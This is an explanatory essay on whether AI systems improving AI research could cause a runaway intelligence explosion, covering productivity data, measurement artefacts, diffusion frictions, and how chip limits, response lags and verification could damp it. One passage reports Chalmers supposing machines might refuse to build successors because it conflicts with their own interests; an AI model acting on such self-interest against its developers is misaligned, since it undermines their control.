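AI had already taken over a large part of the work. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The company also tracks how much of its research and development Claude, its AI system, completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

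Shares like these are a poor measure of speed. If a quarter of all research work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. It is also easier to count code than to judge its value. The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but nobody claims that AI progress became eight times faster.

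Estimates of the productivity gain are much lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. Self-reports deserve caution because a 2025 METR study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

AI systems perform unevenly on research tasks. They generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam sees no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

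Cunningham and colleagues used the productivity figures to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. With a ratio of 1, the next doubling of efficiency requires twice the research effort. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must therefore double research productivity, a gain of about 15 percent per point.

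Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. If productivity really grew fourfold over that period, it gained about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. If it only doubled, it gained about 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration was under way, although the loop seemed to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues likewise write that the gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it.

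The conclusion is fragile because the threshold depends on how fast efficiency is improving. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, for all stages of development combined, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of about 7 percent per point, which a gain of 9 percent would exceed. With the estimate of 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18 percent. The observed gain is also an average over more than a year, so the current gain is higher if most of it came from the latest systems.

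Direct measures of capability show fast progress but no clear break. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, about thirteen months apart, the pace was close to 16 points a year. Research staff and the supply of chips were multiplying over the same period, so the steady pace does not show that progress would have continued at that rate without this growth.

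METR's time horizon has risen faster. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli gives a doubling time of four to seven months. METR's table of January 2026 showed that growth had accelerated, with the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR's longest task takes a person about 16 hours, so by May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least that length. The measure with the strongest sign of acceleration can therefore no longer track the systems that matter most.

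### Explosions that come from the measure

A doubling time can shorten because of the measure chosen. Ord likens one such measure, METR's time horizon, to the average time between failures. Suppose an AI system gets 90 percent of its tasks right, and its reliability then rises by 2.5 percentage points a year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92.5% | 13.3 |
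| 2 | 95% | 20 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 |
| 4 | 100% | infinite |

The middle column rises in a straight line, while the last column follows an exact hyperbola, doubling first in two years and then in one. Someone who saw only the last column could mistake steady progress for an approaching singularity.

Ord explains this with a distinction from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the edge, where nothing infinite happens. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates and could be removed by changing them, unlike the one at the centre. An infinite time horizon would be like the singularity at the edge. The system would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but another system might still solve harder problems with less computing power.

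Changing the scale can also turn exponential growth into linear growth. A rise of 14 points a year on Epoch's index is linear. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the same rise more than a millionfold a year. Neither description is the true one, but their test for a self-sustaining loop gives the same answer on both scales because it compares what goes into a round of research with what comes out.

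Taking the logarithm also doesn't change whether growth is singular, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But a measure with a natural maximum, such as reliability, can reach that maximum gradually while another measure goes to infinity. Ord thinks efficiency might do the same. Unlimited computing would solve many problems, but current systems might still do poorly at work that nobody knows how to grade automatically.

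### What would favour a peak or a wave

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a runaway. Large budgets can produce rapid growth even if the feedback from AI to AI research is weak, and feedback that has just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress for some time. He instead proposes a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use. It is the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later systems, and below 1 its effects fade.

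The number can fall as well as rise. In one version of Burtsev's model, research gets harder as capability nears the limit of the current approach. If the number starts at 1.5 and the boost from each gain stays the same, it drops to 1 when capability has covered a third of the distance to the limit. After that, gains no longer reproduce themselves. Progress would look like a runaway at first and then turn into a wave without intervention, although a new approach to AI could start the process again.

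No single company's figures would be enough to detect a runaway, so measurements would have to cover the whole industry. Suppose that each gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to further gains of 0.7 at that company and 0.4 at its rival, which hires the same people and reads the same papers. The 0.7 measured within one company is below the threshold of 1 for a runaway, but the total across both is 1.1.

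| Measurement | Would favour a peak | Would favour a wave |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per point of capability | Passes the threshold and stays above it for several generations of AI | Levels off or falls back |
| Progress with fixed staff and computing power | Speeds up | Slows down |
| Time from one AI system to its successor | Keeps shrinking | Settles at some minimum |
| Abilities that a computer cannot easily check | Rise along with coding and mathematics | Fall behind |

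The experiment in the second row would be the most informative, but it does not happen naturally because companies keep adding staff and chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If progress speeds up after an increase like that, the cause may be the loop or the extra computing. If progress continues at the old pace, that suggests steeply diminishing returns.

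Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams more AI labour or more computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expect little gain from more researchers alone but a large gain from both, computing power is what limits progress, and a runaway could not happen until more chips were available.

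## Frictions that slow change without anyone deciding to

Even if AI research accelerated out of control, most people would encounter the results through products, employers and public services, which change at their own speed. Experiments take time, firms reorganise slowly, and customers keep using what they know. These frictions affect whether a sudden advance in a laboratory causes sudden change elsewhere.

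### Why More expected a surge

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's concept, Max More disputed the assumption that superintelligence would follow almost automatically once machines reached the human level. He had no doubt that engineers would eventually build human-level AI, but he pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. A machine that only thought faster would have little advantage over a community of researchers who divided the work.

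Max More found it hard to believe that a superintelligence would transform the world within hours, days or at most a few weeks. He argued that it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything physical, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of large organisations. He concluded that the effects would be gradual even if the superintelligence itself arrived suddenly. He cited the office computer as a precedent. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, and it improved only when they redesigned their work around the machines.

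More allowed that physical change could be fast if advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first. He also thought that one or a few superintelligences would make little difference, while millions working together would bring swift improvements, though still no rupture. This part of his case has held up least well, because a company can now run many copies of a new AI system as soon as it has finished training it. Slow experiments and organisations still limit the pace of change.

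In June 2025, More returned to the argument in *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*. He added electrification to his precedents and counted differing national regulations and public distrust among the brakes. One of his examples is customer-management software, which works well only if salespeople trust one another enough to share their leads. More capable software doesn't solve that problem, because it results from what the firm rewards.

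### A simple resistive term

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point in the 1998 discussion when he wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly. If a small group began to pull ahead of the rest of humanity, glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt its progress, and the group would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities.

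As mathematics, the claim is too strong. The equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1, reaches infinity after one year. Subtracting a resistance proportional to A gives

dA/dt = A² − cA

If c is 1 or more, growth never starts. If c is 0.5, the resistance cancels half of the growth at first, but A still reaches infinity after about 1.4 years. Even if c is 0.9, this takes only about 2.6 years. The resistance grows in proportion to A and the feedback in proportion to A squared, so if the feedback is larger at the start, the gap between them widens. A resistive term is certain to remove the singularity only if it eventually outgrows the feedback, as the ceiling term in Ord's equations does. A minimum time for each round also removes the singularity, however strong the feedback is.

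Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, a comment posted to the Extropians list, called Benford's main point "rather questionable". A superintelligence might find a way around every source of resistance, and an interruption might be only temporary. Vinge suspected that some barriers people regard as immovable were misconceptions, and he expected superhuman beings to soon have their own infrastructure. But Nielsen took one idea from Benford that he had not fully appreciated before. The time a change takes for an individual and for a large group need not be closely related, and each timescale needs its own argument.

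### The part that stays slow

Thorstad's tenfold limit is one case of a general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work becomes m times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. The unchanged part still takes 1 − s, and the accelerated part takes s/m.

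| Share of the work sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once machines do 90 percent of the work a hundred times as fast, speeding them up further barely shortens the whole process. Raising their share to 99 percent, at the same speed, makes the process more than five times as fast as it was. A forecast therefore depends more on how much of the work AI can't speed up than on how fast AI is.

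The formula also sets a minimum time for each round of AI development. If a round takes a year and a tenth of that time cannot be shortened, no round can take less than about five weeks. A technology that doubled every five weeks would still grow much faster than More's word "gradual" suggests.

The formula applies to a single project and doesn't limit how many can run at once. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in patient trials. If AI eliminated the other four years, each drug would still take six years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. But if AI also found ten times as many promising drugs, and hospitals could test them all, ten times as many would reach patients after the same six-year wait.

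The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Producing anything requires many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Growth therefore depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Farmers, for example, became so productive that food is now a small part of spending in rich countries, so doubling their productivity again would add little to total output.

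In a simple version of their model, output is

Y = (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where X is the amount done of each task and ρ (rho) is below zero. The further ρ is below zero, the less one task can make up for another. Suppose X starts at 1 for every task, and machines then do nine-tenths of the tasks in unlimited quantity.

| How well tasks replace one another | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
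|---|---|---|
| Partly (ρ = −1) | 10 | 100 |
| Not at all | 1 | 10 |

The bottom right figure is again Thorstad's limit. The same machines can raise output a hundredfold or not at all, depending on how far one task can replace another and on whether people change jobs. Retraining and moving house take time, so people change jobs slowly, which can keep output well below what the technology would allow.

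With ρ at −1 and workers moving freely, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises the limit on output by about 2 percent a year. The United States has also grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Many earlier inventions spread through the whole economy and automated some research, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), but apparently none changed the long-run growth rate. Those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent.

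This record is good evidence that an important technology need not raise growth, but weaker evidence about one that takes over tasks much faster than electricity or computers did. If machines took over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the limit in the same model would rise by 23 percent a year.

### From invention to everyday use

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the most influential recent case for slow effects. Narayanan and Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform economies over decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to depend on the same slow processes as those of other powerful technologies, not because they expect those effects to be minor or predictable. The processes run from invention through application to diffusion, which they divide into early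 adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations and laws.

| Stage | Example | Typical source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Research that takes time |
| Application | A code editor that uses AI | Turning a capability into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning to use the product well |
| Adaptation | Software personalised to an extreme degree | Changing organisations, rules and habits |

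Electrification shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity raised productivity in American factories only slightly. Owners had mostly put electric motors into buildings designed around a steam engine. Large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the flow of production and changed training and management to suit, which they would have had to do even with better motors.

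The step from capability to product can fail too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors were already treating. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

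Figures from 2026 show a similar gap between having AI and gaining from it. In answers to the same Census Bureau question, the share of US firms that reported using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of US firms would use it by about 2031. But a count of firms gives a three-person bakery the same weight as a bank, so it is a poor measure of the share of work that AI affects.

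Large companies have moved faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40 percent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The gains were therefore not reaching more firms, though they may have grown at firms that already had them.

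Software offers a closer look because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the speed-up formula implies that coding is a little over a third of the work of a release. This estimate is rough because more activity isn't the same as more speed, and 180 percent is the top of the range. The downloads point to a separate limit, since faster programming doesn't give users more time to try new software.

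### How fast ChatGPT spread

A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but it takes far longer for them to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor drew this distinction in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". They were answering the standard objection to claims of slow adoption, which is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

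They also objected to the chart that made the figure famous. It compared ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until friends join, and with Spotify, which began by invitation only. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew as fast or faster, yet Threads became "something of a dud". After reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT took about a year to reach 200 million.

This last point is now weaker evidence of a slowdown, because growth had picked up again by October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 800 million weekly users. The evidence on how people use AI is stronger. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users turned to them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent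 in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

Narayanan makes the same point with working hours. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all hours worked. If AI halved the time needed for that work, total output per hour would rise by a few percent at most.

Some of the old friction has gone. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had to buy a computer first, and they learned gradually as prices fell and websites multiplied. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI has no such gradual introduction. New capabilities reach users at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has sped up diffusion slightly but made it feel much faster.

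### A loop that needs no customers

Slow adoption in hospitals and factories does not necessarily slow a feedback loop that runs inside a few AI companies. The people who design AI systems are also the first to use them, and they do not need a sales team to persuade them or a new law to permit them to do so. Anthropic's AI was already writing most of the company's code when only about a fifth of American firms used AI.

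Scott Alexander, who contributed to the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay barely mentioned AI systems improving themselves. They replied that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better design can't remove them.

The reply combines two kinds of bottleneck. Bottlenecks in deploying AI, such as hospital procedures and employment law, can slow a company's research only indirectly, by delaying the revenue that pays for chips. Bottlenecks in building AI, such as chip production and experiments, affect the loop directly, but the evidence is mixed on whether more artificial researchers could make up for scarce computing power. The argument is therefore strong for AI's effects on the economy and much weaker for what happens inside a laboratory.

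AI developers might also need real-world use to improve their systems. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the possibility that nobody can develop human-level AI "in an ivory tower". If a system can learn to run a building site or a negotiation only by taking part in real ones, slow adoption also slows research. Narayanan similarly argues that adoption limits how fast innovation can go. Self-driving car companies, for example, had to put their cars on real roads to learn how they fail, and had to expand gradually because mistakes could kill people.

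In 1998 Sandberg asked how small a group could keep developing technology indefinitely on its own. Advanced projects need specialists from many fields, and he guessed that the answer lay between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. Artificial specialists would reduce the number of people needed for research, but they would do less for chip factories, which depend on thousands of suppliers.

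Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems start improving themselves. If it is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong. They have made at least one forecast that others can soon check, which is that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

Even if that forecast is correct, it will not settle what comes later. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Kendiukhov's model shows how both could be true, with ten years of ordinary growth before the break.

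AI may also remove some frictions. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its systems into their work. If AI agents could do that job, a shortage of engineers would no longer hold up adoption. Agents might also rewrite a firm's old software or train its staff. They would be less able to shorten delays caused by conflicting interests. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. They also argue that competition in law and science can turn faster work into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

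### A century in a decade

A world with plenty of friction could still change very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring as much technological progress in less than ten years as a century would at the recent pace.

Their argument rests on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the work each unit of computing can do grows about tenfold. Together these would multiply AI's research effort by 25 a year. The total hardly changes while AI contributes little, but if AI's contribution ever equals the human one and keeps growing at that pace, the total becomes thirteen times as large within a year.

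Thirteen times the effort produces less than thirteen times the progress, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. The forecast of a century's progress in a decade requires technology as a whole to advance ten times as fast. By the speed-up formula, AI must then speed up more than nine-tenths of the work. If it can speed up 95 percent, it has to do that part 19 times as fast. If it can speed up only 85 percent, even unlimited intelligence would not be enough, unless researchers find methods that avoid the slow steps or run many more projects in parallel.

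MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven for this reason. They think it would be greatest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can reason or simulate, and smaller in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A tenfold average could therefore include some fields that speed up far more than that and others that hardly speed up at all.

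To show what a tenfold acceleration would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. History would take the same course if everything sped up equally, but people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse liken this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

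### Which quantities friction slows

A delay affects a single jump and continued growth differently. Suppose ten firms adopt each new technology one year apart, the first after one year and the last after ten. If one invention adds £100 million to each firm's annual output and nothing follows it, their total annual output rises by £100 million each year for ten years, so the jump becomes a gradual rise, as More predicted.

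Suppose the technology doubles in quality every year, and each firm's output is proportional to the quality of the version it uses. Most firms are years behind, so total output is only about a tenth of what it would be if they all used the latest version. But output still doubles every year, because a fixed delay postpones growth without lowering its rate. Growth slows only if firms fall further and further behind, or if output is limited by steps that the technology does not improve. Both are plausible for the economy as a whole, so friction probably slows total output more than any other quantity.

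Employment and construction change only when managers reorganise or builders build. The capability of the best AI systems depends much less on customers' habits and more on chips, experiments and money. Capability can therefore get far ahead of use, so output or profit figures give poor warning of how advanced the technology has become.

Some AI systems can also harm people who never adopt them, such as a system that breaks into other people's computers. Such systems are an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, giving societies many chances to shape them. Their view does hold for a hospital tool or a lending system.

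Friction also slows the response to AI. The habits and procedures that delay a ministry's use of AI also delay the rules it writes about AI.

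## What deliberate damping requires

Deliberate damping is an intended delay or change of course, unlike the delays that slow hospitals and ministries cause whether or not anyone wants them. A society notices that a technology is doing harm or growing too fast, decides what to do and acts, and the action reduces the growth. This is negative feedback, like the thermostat that von Foerster and his colleagues imagined for population. A thermostat works if its thermometer is accurate, its switch controls the boiler, and nobody else is heating the house.

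The claim that a society could damp a runaway technology in this way rests on four premises:

1. Growth depends on inputs that somebody can control, such as chips, electricity, capital or skilled staff.
2. The warning arrives early enough for a response to matter.
3. Enough of the people and organisations behind the growth agree to hold back.
4. Rivals do not undo the restraint, and growth does not make up the lost ground afterwards.

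Each premise can be partly true. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. She wrote that they count a temporary pause as no pause at all, and call a law worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects.

### Inputs that somebody can restrict

Chips are the easiest input to restrict. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, inspectors can count them, and a large number of them in one place needs a power supply that is hard to hide.

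The standard model of AI research, in which the pace of progress is proportional to computing power raised to the power λ, gives a rough estimate of what a cap on computing power would achieve. With λ at 0.6, halving computing power slows progress by about a third, and cutting it to a tenth slows progress by three-quarters. But the cap doesn't change the exponent on capability, which measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If that exponent is above 1, the same explosion still happens, and halving computing power only makes it take about one and a half times as long.

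The model treats chips only as hardware for running artificial researchers. If useful experiments must also grow with the largest AI systems, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two models assumes, freezing the supply of chips would stop most progress. The dispute over whether a chip shortage would block an intelligence explosion therefore also bears on whether governments could prevent one by restricting chips.

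A limit on the size of training runs becomes less effective over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a limit set at a tenth of what a dangerous system requires would prevent its training for about two years, and a limit set at a hundredth for about four. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published by Aaron Scher and colleagues in 2025, would restrict both large-scale training and research that leads towards superintelligence.

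Research results are harder to restrict than chips, but people have restricted them before. Grace describes a system in which a journal checks a result, records who found it first and withholds the details. Physicists used a similar arrangement in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Most of the other measures on her list are ordinary decisions: investors move their money, researchers decline a job, chip sellers choose their customers, and laboratories publish less of what would help their competitors.

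### Knowing soon enough

The second premise faces a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, people and firms depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) includes his summary of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

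Societies have controlled some technological risks, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares about forty years of cases and finds that three kinds of risk have been manageable. The first comes from new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a novel engine that emits gases chemists already understand. The second comes from complex systems with a few expert operators and many layers of precaution, such as civil aviation. The third comes from scientific research, which public funders can suspend.

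Societies have had less success controlling technologies when scientists discovered a new way that a product causes harm after it was in wide use, when the harm depended on how people reacted to the technology, and when one name covered many loosely related capabilities. The article puts AI in this last group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A law covering such a broad category can easily restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

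But AI arguably belongs in more than one group. Training the largest systems resembles aviation, because a few expert organisations do it in a few places. But once a system is on sale, millions of people use it for purposes its makers never considered. Control is therefore easiest before release, when least is known about the effects, as Collingridge would have predicted.

In many of the successful cases, regulation lagged for years and then caught up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. Ord gives a reason to doubt that regulation could safely lag during a fast AI feedback loop. Larger jumps from one system to the next would take away the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

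According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge's own answer was for societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. This approach did not depend on better foresight. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. The largest AI data centres have all four of the features he identified as warning signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

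He also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners expected demand to grow, built extra power stations just in case, and then watched consumers use the extra supply, which seemed to confirm the forecast. AI companies could get into a similar circle if they build data centres because they expect more capable systems, and the data centres then make those systems possible.

Collingridge's advice conflicts with the first premise. A huge data centre is easy to find and inspect, but its owners have billions invested in it and so have reason to resist closing it. A small data centre is cheap to abandon but easy to hide.

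### How much a late response can do

A simple model shows why delay matters so much. Let x be how far a technology's capability exceeds the level that a society can safely handle. Left alone, x grows at a rate g. The society pushes back with strength c, but noticing, deciding and acting take time, so at any moment it is responding to the value that x had T months earlier:

dx/dt = gx(t) − cx(t − T)

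If the society responds without a lag, any c greater than g makes x shrink. A lag makes it respond to an old value of x, which is lower than the current value while x is rising. If it pushes harder to compensate, it keeps pushing after x has started to fall, overshoots, and eases off too late, which sets off another rise.

Suppose x grows at a steady rate s, so that it is proportional to e^(st). Substituting this into the equation gives

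s = g − ce^(−sT)

The best choice of c brings s down to g − 1/T. A weaker correction leaves faster growth, and a stronger one produces swings that grow faster than this rate. A response that comes T months late can therefore subtract at most 1/T from the growth rate. To stop the growth entirely, 1/T must be greater than g, so no correction works, however strong, if gT is 1 or more. This condition is a special case of a theorem that the mathematician N. D. Hayes proved in 1950.

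If a quantity doubles every four months, g is 0.173 a month and the lag has to be under about 5.8 months. If it doubles every seven months, the lag has to be under about 10 months. Tadepalli gives four to seven months as the range of doubling times for METR's time horizon, and the table uses four.

| Lag | Corrections that stop the growth, as multiples of g | Slowest growth achievable |
|---|---|---|
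| 1 month | 1 to 8.4 | growth stops |
| 3 months | 1 to 2.4 | growth stops |
| 5 months | 1 to 1.2 | growth stops |
| 12 months | none | doubles every 7.7 months |
| 24 months | none | doubles every 5.3 months |

As the lag grows, the range of correction strengths that work narrows well before it disappears. With a lag of five months, a correction just below the range lets x keep growing, and one about 25 percent stronger makes x oscillate more and more widely. A parliament that takes two years to respond can at best lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to 5.3.

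If growth is super-exponential, the longest workable lag keeps shrinking. In the worked version of Ord's four-phase path, it falls from almost three years to about six weeks as the doubling time falls from two years to one month.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Governments do not respond in exact proportion to a problem, and a society cannot erase what its engineers have learned. The result also depends on which measure of AI progress best tracks the danger, and nobody knows which one does. METR's time horizon doubles every few months, while Epoch's capability index climbs in a nearly straight line.

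A society can escape the limit in three ways. First, it can set rules in advance that take effect automatically when a system crosses a threshold, which reduces the lag to the time needed to measure the system. Ord mentions speed limits on the monthly increase in capability and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Second, it can cap inputs, which lowers g. Third, it can respond to the value it forecasts x will have when the response takes effect.

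Relying on forecasts has its own risk. With a lag of a year and a doubling time of four months, the forecaster has to allow for an eightfold rise. If the doubling time is really three months, the rise is sixteenfold, and a response based on the forecast is half as strong as it should be. All three escapes also require a society to commit before it has seen the harm, and Collingridge thought it would know too little at that stage to justify doing so.

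### Whether enough actors hold back

Vinge argues in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that a ban only lets somebody else get there first, which directly contradicts the third premise.

Chalmers, who thought motivation was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, was less certain. He thought people might not want to build the machines, or others might stop them by legal, financial or military means, although he doubted that this could work indefinitely. He also suggested that the machines might decline to build successors, either because they were designed to or because they saw that it was against their interests. But when he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not attempt it, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

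This reasoning assumes that getting there first is worthwhile. Grace tests the assumption with a series of simple games. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe if either player builds, in which both players lose 10 units. The table shows the average result for the first player.

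| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. Both hold back if they trust each other; otherwise, both build and end up worse off.

Which game the players are in depends on the chance of catastrophe. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance is below 45 percent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90 percent. In between, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Grace admits that the payoffs are invented, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would surely be worse than losing a race. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the middle range widens to about 8 to 90 percent. The typical machine-learning researcher in a survey that Grace cites put the chance of human extinction from AI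 at 5 to 10 percent, which is at the lower edge of that range.

Vinge's claim is therefore true for developers who think the danger is small. It is true for those who think the danger is moderate only if they expect their rivals to build, and it is false for those who think the danger is overwhelming.

Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one of her examples, an unsafe system has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and the careful side's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero if it puts all its effort into safety. The careful side should still choose safety, because making the likely winner safer matters more than the lost chance of winning. This conclusion depends heavily on the rival using the safety work, and Grace describes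 her models as flawed. Still, they show that knowing the other side is racing isn't enough to decide what to do.

Restraint can also arise without a treaty. Grace points out that people everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it would do them no good, and avoid many other things for fear of disapproval. Countries have become similarly cautious about human cloning without an agreement that binds them all. Grace adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so.

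The comparison with sand is weak because there is no profit in eating sand. A developer who expects large profits and only a small risk will not stop just because better information is available. Norms and stigma are more promising, but they usually take years to form, so the problem of lag remains.

In the middle range of Grace's game, each side needs evidence that the other is holding back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check that countries comply with rules on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If several methods are in use, a country has to defeat all of them to cheat. But some of the devices did not yet exist when the report appeared, and nobody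 had tested others against a determined opponent. If a government waits for a crisis before ordering the devices, the time needed to develop them will add to the lag in its response.

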